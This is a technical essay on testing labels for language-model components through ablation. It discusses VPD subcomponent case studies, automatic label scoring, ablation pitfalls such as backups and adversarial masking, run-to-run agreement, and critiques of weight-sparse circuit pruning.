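The test prompts should also differ from the ones used to choose the component. Researchers often choose a component because it contributes strongly to the prediction on some prompt, so deleting it on that same prompt mostly confirms the calculation they used to choose it.

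### Attention to recent tokens

Bushnaq and colleagues used ablation to test a prediction about 1.attn.q:316, a VPD query subcomponent that fires on 96.7% of tokens. From the weights, they expected it to direct attention to recent tokens, because its interaction with the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329 is strongest at short distances. They deleted query subcomponents one at a time over a set of prompts and measured each head's average attention at each distance. Deleting 1.attn.q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that otherwise attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query subcomponent changed the averages very little.

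The layer's 14 other live query subcomponents are a decent set of controls, but they are not matched for size. 1.attn.q:316 has the largest weights of all and fires the most often. Averaging over all tokens also favours it over subcomponents like 1.attn.q:308, which matters only on certain linking verbs. Deleting 1.attn.q:308 could completely redirect attention on those verbs and still barely change the average.

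An attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents, which allows a narrower test. The team subtracted only the contribution of the pair 1.attn.q:316 and 1.attn.k:329, leaving every other pair in place, including those that involve one of these two. This alone eliminated attention to the recent past in the heads that had shown it. 1.attn.q:316 can therefore be labelled as acting together with 1.attn.k:329 to make the model attend to recent tokens.

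The tests measured attention, so the effect on the predicted words is still unknown. That effect depends on what information the heads carry forward. The team found weak evidence that different heads read different parts of the residual stream. If they do, this one subcomponent may help to move several kinds of information.

### From "her" to "his"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The attention output subcomponent 3.attn.o:281 contributes more to that prediction than any other. When the team deleted it, the model's top prediction became "his".

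The model still predicts a possessive pronoun, so this subcomponent seems to affect the pronoun's gender, not whether a pronoun comes next. "Raises *her* over *his* after a female noun" is therefore a better label than "predicts possessive pronouns".

However, this is one prompt, and the team reports only the new top prediction, not its probability. They don't report deleting the second-largest contributor, 2.mlp.down:773, which seems to promote pronouns after verbs whatever the gender. If both descriptions are right, the two deletions should have different effects on a pair of prompts:

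| Deleted | After "The princess lost" | After "The prince lost" |
|---|---|---|
| 3.attn.o:281 | "her" falls, "his" rises | Little change |
| 2.mlp.down:773 | "her" and "his" both fall | "her" and "his" both fall |

Only the top left cell has a published result. Running the tests in all four cells with a few dozen nouns, such as "actress" and "uncle", would test both labels, because each deletion would serve as a control for the other.

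### Closing an angle bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the two subcomponents with the largest direct contributions, first separately and then together. The last column here converts their probabilities into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and gives the drop from the intact model:

| Deleted | Probability of ">" | Drop in log-odds |
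|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | – |
| 3.mlp.down:1414 | 0.158 | 1.86 |
| 2.mlp.down:1560 | 0.243 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | 3.22 |

Whether the effects of two deletions add up depends on the scale used to measure them. In log-odds, the drops from the two single deletions sum to about 3.2, the same as the drop from deleting both subcomponents together, so the two contributions add. In probability, the single drops are 0.389 and 0.304. They sum to 0.693, which is more than the starting probability of 0.547, so the subcomponents may seem to overlap. This happens because a probability can't fall below zero, and the same change in a token's logit changes its probability less when that probability is near zero. Adding a fixed amount to one token's logit always raises its log-odds by that amount.

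This is a little surprising because 2.mlp.down:1560 also feeds 3.mlp.down:1414 through two subcomponents in the last layer, so deleting 2.mlp.down:1560 and 3.mlp.down:1414 together should count that shared route only once. Either the route contributes little on this prompt or some other effect offsets the overlap.

The lost probability went to other delimiters, such as ")" and a comma. The team concludes that the altered model still detects that a delimiter is open, but not that it needs an angle bracket to close it. Deleting these two components makes some other closing delimiters more likely, so the label "predicts closing delimiters" would be wrong for them, and "selects the angle bracket among closing delimiters" is more precise.

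Where the probability goes can distinguish two deletions that lower ">" by nearly the same amount. The team also deleted groups of attention output subcomponents at the token "v":

- With the layer 1 group gone, ">" falls to 0.015, and the most likely next token is the marker for the end of a text, at only 0.056.
- With the layer 2 group gone, ">" falls to 0.02, but ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and "]" from 0.015 to 0.075.
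- With the layer 3 group gone, apart from 3.attn.o:806, ">" falls only to 0.498.

The model still predicts some kind of closing bracket after the layer 2 deletion, but makes no strong prediction after the layer 1 deletion. The small effect in layer 3 is a useful control because it shows that deleting attention output doesn't always ruin the bracket prediction.

All these results come from a single prompt, and the team chose the subcomponents by analysing that same prompt. The results don't show whether 3.mlp.down:1414 also helps to close an HTML tag, or whether it has no effect when ">" means "greater than".

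### Rewriting the emoticon subcomponent

An edit can replace a component's effect with one that is easy to recognise. Bushnaq and colleagues did this to one of six emoticon subcomponents they found in layer 2's down-projection matrix. All six activate on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same characters in other uses. The web version of the paper includes their automatic labels. Five mention an effect on the output, for example "predicts emoticons and smiley faces". The sixth subcomponent, 2.mlp.down:2359, which the team edited, is labelled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon".

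The goal was to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Changing what follows a colon in general would not do, because colons have many other uses. The team instead kept the read direction V and replaced the write direction U with

U′ = −α u_o / |u_o|

where u_o is the unembedding vector for the token "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The new weight matrix is

W′ = W − (U + α u_o / |u_o|) Vᵀ

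Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old subcomponent, and the remaining term adds its replacement. (A figure caption in the paper describes the new direction as added to the old one, which would preserve the original effect, but the formula replaces the old direction.) The new term has a minus sign because Vᵀ*x* is negative where this subcomponent fires. For example, if Vᵀ*x* is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent writes a vector of length 6 in the direction of "o". On an input that doesn't match V, it writes almost nothing.

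The edit mainly tests the read direction. If 2.mlp.down:2359 responds only to the start of an emoticon, "o" should become likely there and nowhere else. The edit can't show what the subcomponent did before the edit, because it discards the old write direction. To test the claim that these subcomponents predict emoticons, one would have to delete them and check whether ")" and "D" become less likely after a colon that starts an emoticon.

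To measure success, the team took the average probability of "o" on the tokens where the subcomponent is active. It measured unwanted changes in two ways:

- The surrounding measure is the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after a token where the subcomponent is causally important.
- The global measure is the same divergence on tokens from the whole dataset where the subcomponent is not causally important.

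These measures evaluate the subcomponent more than its label. Suppose the subcomponent also fired on the colon in "10:30". The edited model would tend to write "10:o", and the scoring would count this as a success because it sorts tokens by whether the subcomponent fires. Testing the label would require someone to mark the real emoticons independently of where the subcomponent fires.

For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices that one adds to an existing weight matrix. The adapters changed the same down-projection matrix. Each training example was a token where 2.mlp.down:2359 is causally important, plus the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded "o" after that token and penalised changes to the other predictions. The following table shows which method caused less unwanted change for a given probability of "o":

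| Training examples for the adapter | Surrounding measure | Global measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter | Manual edit |
| 947 | Adapter | Adapter |

The manual edit therefore outperformed only an adapter trained on very little data, and only on text unlike that adapter's training examples. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the subcomponent's causal importance was used to find the emoticon examples they were trained on.

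Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to emoticons. They also describe the investigation as very preliminary and note that a whole layer lies between the edit and the output, which may explain some of the unwanted changes. The edit shows that a read direction can be specific enough to control a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how many of the other 10,000 are.

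### An edit chosen by its label

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a Goodfire hackathon project on German, is a better test of a label because the label determined which subcomponent to edit. The project first rescaled 16 subcomponents related to German, but this often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. It then used the labels to choose the one subcomponent whose label named only German, and editing that one spared French and Spanish.

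The control was a rank-one adapter trained on only the value matrix that contains the German subcomponent. Both edits had the same goal and the same instruction to preserve English, with no mention of other languages. The adapter severely damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The selectivity therefore came from the subcomponent itself, not from its place in the model.

The single-subcomponent edit also needed much less data. Training it on about 4 German tokens reduced performance on German to chance with little damage to English, while adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens. The author calls this cheating in a sense, because the decomposition and labelling had already used a lot of German text.

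### Automatic scores for neurons and features

Studying components one at a time is impractical for 10,000 labels. Researchers have automated the test for neurons and sparse autoencoder units. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) rates tests of a description against the model's output as the most rigorous kind.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, scored descriptions of about 12,000 units in four language models, including 2,560 MLP neurons. For each unit, they gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and forced the unit's activation to four increasing values, which produced 12 short texts. It is hard to find a value that has a clear effect without ruining the text, so they chose values that produced fixed amounts of KL divergence from the normal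 model. They repeated this with two other units chosen at random. A judge model then read the description and had to pick the matching set of texts from the three, which it would do correctly a third of the time by guessing.

In output tests on one group of units from Google's Gemma 2, descriptions based on the most strongly activating inputs scored 49%. Descriptions based on the tokens that became more likely when the unit was amplified scored 55%, and those based on projecting the unit onto the vocabulary scored 57%. The order was reversed in tests of which inputs activate a unit. Descriptions that combined the different kinds of evidence did best overall. VPD's labels may be similarly weak on output tests, because Gemini wrote them without evidence of each subcomponent's own effect.

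*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) uses a score that takes less compute and needs no judge. The method amplifies a unit tenfold on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checks whether tokens from the unit's vocabulary projection become more likely. For a token with probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of size |V|, the score is the increase in *p*(1 − *r*/|V|). High scores appear mostly in later layers. The score tests the projection, but it could test a label if tokens named in the label replaced the projected tokens.

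Neither procedure carries over directly to weight components. One can force a sparse autoencoder unit to be active on any prompt, but a subcomponent writes in proportion to how well the input matches its read direction. The prompt "In my experience," is a poor match for an emoticon detector, so the subcomponent would write very little even if its contribution were multiplied by ten. The method in *From Input to Output* suits subcomponents better, because it intervenes only in contexts where the unit is already active. It also lowers the score of a description that covers tokens the unit suppresses. On the bracket prompt, this rule would penalise "closing delimiters" as a label for 3.mlp.down:1414, because that subcomponent raises ">" at the expense of ")".

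A component can also be amplified instead of deleted. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single sparse autoencoder unit rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. The study therefore steers each unit in both directions, but notes that steering puts the model in states it would not normally reach. The equivalent for a subcomponent is to multiply it by 2 or by −1. VPD's training only used multipliers between 0 and 1, so a surprising result outside that range might not be evidence against the label.

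### Extending the scores to weight components

No published study appears to have scored output claims for weight components at this scale. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show which next tokens become more or less likely when each of their example weights is removed, but their rules don't cover those tokens, so these changes don't count toward the score.

Mayner ran tests similar to output tests on the 67-million-parameter model, using 60 prompts that require a closing delimiter and 16 that require a possessive pronoun. The tests compared ways of grouping subcomponents and did not involve labels, but they show why a score needs a measure of unwanted effects, since a large drop in the probability of the right answer can be part of much wider damage. Groups of subcomponents that tend to matter together were much more necessary for the right answer than groups formed by another method. On one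 prompt, deleting the first kind of group lowered the log-probability of ")" by 18.26, compared with 4.67 for the second kind. But on the delimiter prompts, deleting the first kind also disturbed unrelated predictions more, with an average KL divergence 6.18 higher. KL divergence is never negative, so the average for the first kind must be at least 6.18, which is a very large disturbance.

A version of the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues for subcomponents could work like this:

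1. Choose ten passages of held-out text where the subcomponent fires.
2. In each passage, delete it at the firing token and list the tokens whose probability changes most, there and at later positions.
3. Repeat this in the same passage with two other subcomponents of the same matrix that have similar activations at that token.
4. Give a judge the label and the three lists, and ask which list the label describes.

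All three lists use the same passage, so the judge can't succeed just by matching the label to the topic of the text. Suitable controls should usually exist, because the model uses about nine subcomponents per matrix at an average token, though only about three in layer 1. Closely related controls would make the test much harder. If all three lists came from emoticon subcomponents, "predicts emoticons and smiley faces" would probably fit each of them, and the judge would have to guess.

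For 10,000 subcomponents, this takes about 300,000 short runs of a small model and 100,000 judgements. With so many labels, some useless ones will score well by chance. A judge who guesses will get at least seven of ten passages right about 2% of the time, so if every label were useless, roughly 200 would score that well. If those were tested on ten new passages, about four would do so again.

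## How ablation results can mislead

An ablation result depends on what the rest of the model does once a component is gone. Other components may do the same job, so the output hardly changes and the component looks less important than it is. Ablation may also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the output changes for reasons that have little to do with the component's label.

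### Backups and cancelling pairs

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found backups of this kind. For 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, it searched for sets of neurons that could reproduce a model's next-token prediction by themselves. A median of 12 neurons was enough. Removing a set of 20 typically cut the predicted token's probability to 12% of its original value. But for a few prompts, including those whose answers were "mirror" and "read", removing a small set that could reproduce the prediction left much of the probability intact, evidently because other neurons supported the same token.

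Two hypothetical pairs of components show how backups differ from components that cancel. In the backup pair, A and B each write 1, and a later unit outputs their sum, capped at 1. In the cancelling pair, A adds 5 to a token's logit and B subtracts 5.

| Components present | Output of the backup pair | Output of the cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 5 |
| B only | 1 | −5 |
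| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one component at a time would suggest that neither member of the backup pair matters and that both members of the cancelling pair do. Deleting both members of a pair together would suggest that the backup pair matters and the cancelling pair does not.

VPD requires that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Under this rule, both members of the cancelling pair are important, but one member of the backup pair can count as unimportant as long as the other is important. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 may therefore still be needed if the other member of its pair is removed.

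### Zero, mean and other replacements

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0. Mean ablation fixes it at its average over some collection of text, so only its variation disappears. Suppose a component's activation is 12 on verbs and 10 on everything else, and a tenth of the tokens are verbs, so the average is 10.2. At a verb, zero ablation removes 12 and mean ablation removes 1.8. Mean ablation is the better test of the label "signals verbs", because zero ablation would mostly measure the effect of removing a constant that the rest of the model adapted to during training.

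The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a conclusion. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a single attention head seemed to drive one sparse autoencoder unit under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation. No head had output exactly zero during training, so later layers reacted unpredictably. Ablating the same head lowered another unit's activation by about 30% under both methods, which makes that result easier to trust.

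*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) picks the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. Any remaining damage then comes from information that no constant could supply.

Deleting a rank-one piece from a weight matrix has the same effect as setting that piece's activation to 0. Bushnaq and colleagues' point that working on weights avoids having to choose a replacement value is therefore only partly true. The choice matters for a subcomponent like 3.attn.o:806, which seems mainly to set the typical size of activations. Fixing its activation at the average would preserve most of that size and show whether the subcomponent carries any information about brackets. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use mean ablation on rank-one pieces of weight matrices and repeat some tests with zero ablation in case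 the choice affects the results.

Mean ablation can average over different data. Yan and colleagues use examples of the task they study, while Gao and colleagues use the model's whole training distribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) argues that the choice of ablation determines which task is being tested. If every example calls for a name, averaging over those examples preserves the information that a name comes next, so the test covers only how the model picks the right name. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name comes next.

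Two interventions can give opposite results for the same circuit (a set of parts that together produce a behaviour). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports that a circuit for refusing requests recovered 85% of the gap in refusals under a soft intervention based on contrasting prompts, but pushed the model towards complying under hard ablation. A score with a minimum of zero would have hidden this reversal.

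### Partial, random and adversarial ablation

A test can also remove components by different amounts. Take 100 of the cancelling pairs from the table and suppose that someone has wrongly called all 200 components unimportant. The types of ablation differ greatly in whether they reveal the mistake:

| Ablation | What happens to each component | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Activation becomes 0 | 0 |
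| Mean | Activation stays at its average | 0 |
| Partial | All components drop to half strength | 0 |
| Random | Each gets its own random strength from 0 to 1 | Typically about 20, up or down |
| Adversarial | An optimiser picks the strengths that do most damage | 500 |

Random ablation strengths break the cancellation within each pair, but the errors from different pairs mostly offset one another. The adversary keeps every A and removes every B, so the errors accumulate.

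In VPD, a subcomponent with causal importance *g* runs at strength

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) *r*

where *r* is between 0 and 1. Simple masking sets *r* to 0, which reduces each subcomponent to exactly its importance. Random masking draws *r* at random, and adversarial masking adjusts it step by step to increase the error. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary after finding that training with random masks alone gave decompositions that an adversary could make worse than random guessing.

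### Six subcomponents or 150

After "The princess lost", the intact 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find which subcomponents produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and optimised new causal importances for this one prompt. They penalised importance while keeping "her" likely. The subcomponents whose importance stayed above zero form a graph, with lines showing how strongly each influences the others.

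Pruning with simple masking left six subcomponents, while pruning with random and adversarial masking left 150. The team then measured the probability of "her" for both graphs under all three kinds of masking:

| Masking | Six subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

With simple masking, the six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. A common score makes this look like a success. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as

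(circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the average result with only those parts active. If "her" has almost no probability when everything is off, the small graph scores about 0.895/0.586 = 1.53, although a perfect circuit would score 1. The excess arises because simple masking also removes subcomponents that favour other words. The six can raise "her", but they can't hold down those competing predictions once an adversary switches some of them back on.

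Random masking neither exposes the problem nor fixes it when used for pruning. The team used it to prune a graph to 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masking. Trying another prompt may not help either. On "The lady lost", the six subcomponents again gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with simple masking, though only 0.275 with random masking.

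The larger graph is also incomplete, since its 0.443 is below the model's 0.586. The adversary had only four optimisation steps. The graph's size also depends on the penalty for importance, which was much weaker than for the small graph, so 150 is not the true number of subcomponents that predict "her".

A label drawn from the small graph can still be right about what a subcomponent contributes. The small graph's six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest contributors in the two main pathways of the larger graph. Deleting one of them, 3.attn.o:281, from the intact model makes "his" the top prediction, which supports the label "raises *her* after a female noun" independently of the pruning. But the small graph doesn't support labelling the other subcomponents irrelevant to the prediction. It also can't provide labels for subcomponents that suppress competing words, because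 it leaves them out.

The corresponding graph for "The prince lost" shows how a small graph can suggest a wrong label. It also has six subcomponents. Four of them lead from "prince" to the prediction of "his", which suggests the label "carries maleness", but these four also fire in female contexts, though less often. When the team ran the princess prompt with only this graph's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The model may predict "his" by default unless something indicates a woman.

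### A missing layer in the bracket graph

On the prompt "< u , v", simple masking hides the need for a group of subcomponents. The adversarially pruned graph has 158 subcomponents, including five in the attention output of layer 1. Removing those five left the probability of ">" at about 1.000 with simple masking, which suggests that layer 1 attention is unnecessary, but reduced it to 0.021 with adversarial masking.

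Deleting layer 1's attention output in the intact model also nearly eliminates ">", which matches the adversarial result. Layer 1 carries information about the open bracket forward to "v", and this helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening delimiter. Simple masking removes most of the competing predictions, so a weaker signal that bypasses layer 1 is enough to produce ">".

Someone who relied on simple masking might label one of the layer 1 subcomponents "fires inside open angle brackets, but has no effect on closing them". The label could be right about when the subcomponent fires, but the group as a whole does have an effect on closing the brackets.

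### Causal importance is an estimate

A trained network estimates causal importance, so a label checked only against those estimates inherits their errors. If the network wrongly gives a subcomponent an importance of 0 on some word, the labeller never sees that word among the subcomponent's firings, and the label scores higher on the test if it leaves that word out.

Removing the subcomponents estimated to be unimportant raised the model's loss in the earlier reconstruction test, so the estimates are imperfect. Even random masks, which only weaken these subcomponents, raise the cross-entropy from 2.72 to 2.84.

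Adversarial masks reveal much larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of optimisation steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than this uniform baseline, using only changes that the causal importances permit.

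Explanations of single texts must be somewhat robust if they are to add up to an explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up decomposition that has one component for every training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and has an importance of 0 on all others. Simple masking would give perfect results, although the components would amount to a lookup table unrelated to how the model works. Switching on the components for two texts together would ruin both outputs, a kind of failure that adversarial masking detects.

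However, the team argues that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits that are idle on a given text still add a little noise. Suppose 5,000 idle components each add 0.01 to a logit and another 5,000 each subtract the same amount, so their effects cancel. An adversary that removed only the second group would raise the logit by 50, so all 10,000 components would have to count as important, even though the model makes no real use of them. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, such interference can arise because features share a residual stream with too few dimensions, so components that never interact on real text can still have large weights between them.

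Bushnaq and colleagues judge robustness by the ablations that people are likely to perform. Someone who deletes the subcomponents that matter for biology is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text. The adversary can also be too strict by separately removing two rank-one pieces that belong to a single mechanism.

This is a good argument against requiring perfect robustness, but it doesn't fully justify a KL divergence of 40.2. The evaluation keeps each subcomponent's setting the same across a batch of 128 passages to stop the adversary from exploiting noise in individual texts. A mask that does so much damage on average across the batch probably exploits something more systematic. The team thinks much greater robustness is achievable. It has no firm answer to how much is enough, and is unsure whether this decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts.

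Someone checking a label can delete the subcomponent on some tokens where its estimated importance is zero, both alone and together with other subcomponents estimated to be unimportant. If the predictions change substantially, the importance estimate is wrong, and the label may be too narrow even if it matches the estimate perfectly.

### Would another run give the same components?

Training a decomposition starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it with a different random seed and compare the results. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent from one run to the most similar one in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

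| Objects compared | Average best match | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 | – |

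Comparing VPD's 0.28 with the transcoders' 0.81 exaggerates the gap. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions times that of their write directions, so a score of 0.28 corresponds to about 0.53 for each direction. If the transcoder score compares one vector per unit, as is common, 0.53 is the fairer number to compare with 0.81. Much of the remaining gap may come from the training objective, because transcoders trained end to end, as VPD is, agree no better than VPD's individual directions.

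Even so, agreement of about 0.5 is not high. Earlier evidence that the number of live subcomponents stays stable when VPD has more capacity doesn't show that different runs find the same subcomponents, because the counts can match even when the subcomponents differ. This level of agreement also weakens the team's check for whether VPD splits one component into several. They counted how many subcomponents had more than one match in a larger decomposition, where a match meant a similarity above 0.5 between write directions. Only 2.7% did, compared with 57% of transcoder units, which the team took as evidence against splitting. But if a typical write direction's best match has a similarity of only around 0.48, many subcomponents may have no match at all.

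The average of 0.28 also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across the rank-one pieces. They might all have mediocre matches, or about 27% might match perfectly while the rest match no better than before training. In the second case, labels on the matched pieces would probably describe the model, but labels on the rest might describe only how one run divided it up.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct decomposition. Neural networks seem to be highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of the weights work equally well. There may likewise be many equally good sets of components, all mechanistically faithful. The team therefore considers agreement across seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness.

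A model may plausibly have several equally faithful decompositions, which limits what a label can claim. "This component matters on linking verbs after *it* or *there*" can be true of one component in one valid decomposition. The stronger claim that the model has a separate part for these verbs would be doubtful if other equally faithful decompositions divided the computation differently. Comparing vectors across runs isn't enough to decide this, since two runs might contain components with different directions that fire on the same tokens and have the same effect. A better test would be to match components by their firings and ablation effects, then check whether their labels agree. Even then, agreement wouldn't prove that a decomposition is right, because a method can make the same mistake on every run.

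### Readable circuits in weight-sparse models

Weight-sparse transformers need no learned decomposition, but researchers must still choose what to remove when extracting a circuit from one. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, Gao and colleagues prune a model, searching for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that can still perform the task when every other node is held at its average value. At equal training loss, circuits from sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense ones. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

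In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori applied the pruning method to small models trained on simple stories. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they didn't reflect the original models' computations.

One test used pruning to find a circuit for a nonsense task: predicting "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, in prompts like "when rita went to the woods". Pruning found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

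Parts of a circuit can also behave differently once the rest of the model is removed. In the real pronoun task, one attention head attends strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model. It gets the right answer in the pruned model only because the remaining value nodes respond almost entirely to names. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original, so the label "question detector" would be accurate only for the pruned model.

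The clearest failure came from a pronoun task with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right on 89% of these prompts and on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits relied on the second name instead and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

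Normalisation can help a pruned model perform a task in a way the original model doesn't. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they did originally. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. This change improved behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but made it worse in another, so it is only a partial fix.

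Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added around 100 nodes for pronoun matching. In the comments, someone who appears to have worked on the original study was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, writing that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The same person praised the demonstration that nodes change their behaviour after pruning. A commenter from the parameter decomposition team described similar problems with VPD graphs and recommended adversarial ablation. The commenter argued that, with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any output by removing nodes whose effects cancel in the right way.

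Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a full reply. In their original paper, they acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. They wrote that full confidence requires causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent.

The paper also contains evidence that is hard to dismiss using Drori's objections. In one circuit, the model seemed to measure how deeply brackets were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. This implied that a very long list would dilute the average, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused the predicted errors in the unpruned model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. If the circuit existed only after pruning, it would be unlikely to help researchers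 predict new mistakes by the full model.

Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is useful. The criticism also doesn't directly affect the labels that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote for single weights, because they remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. Those labels have the opposite weakness, because removing a weight that has a good backup causes almost no change, so the weight may miss their robust threshold even if it has a clear, describable role.
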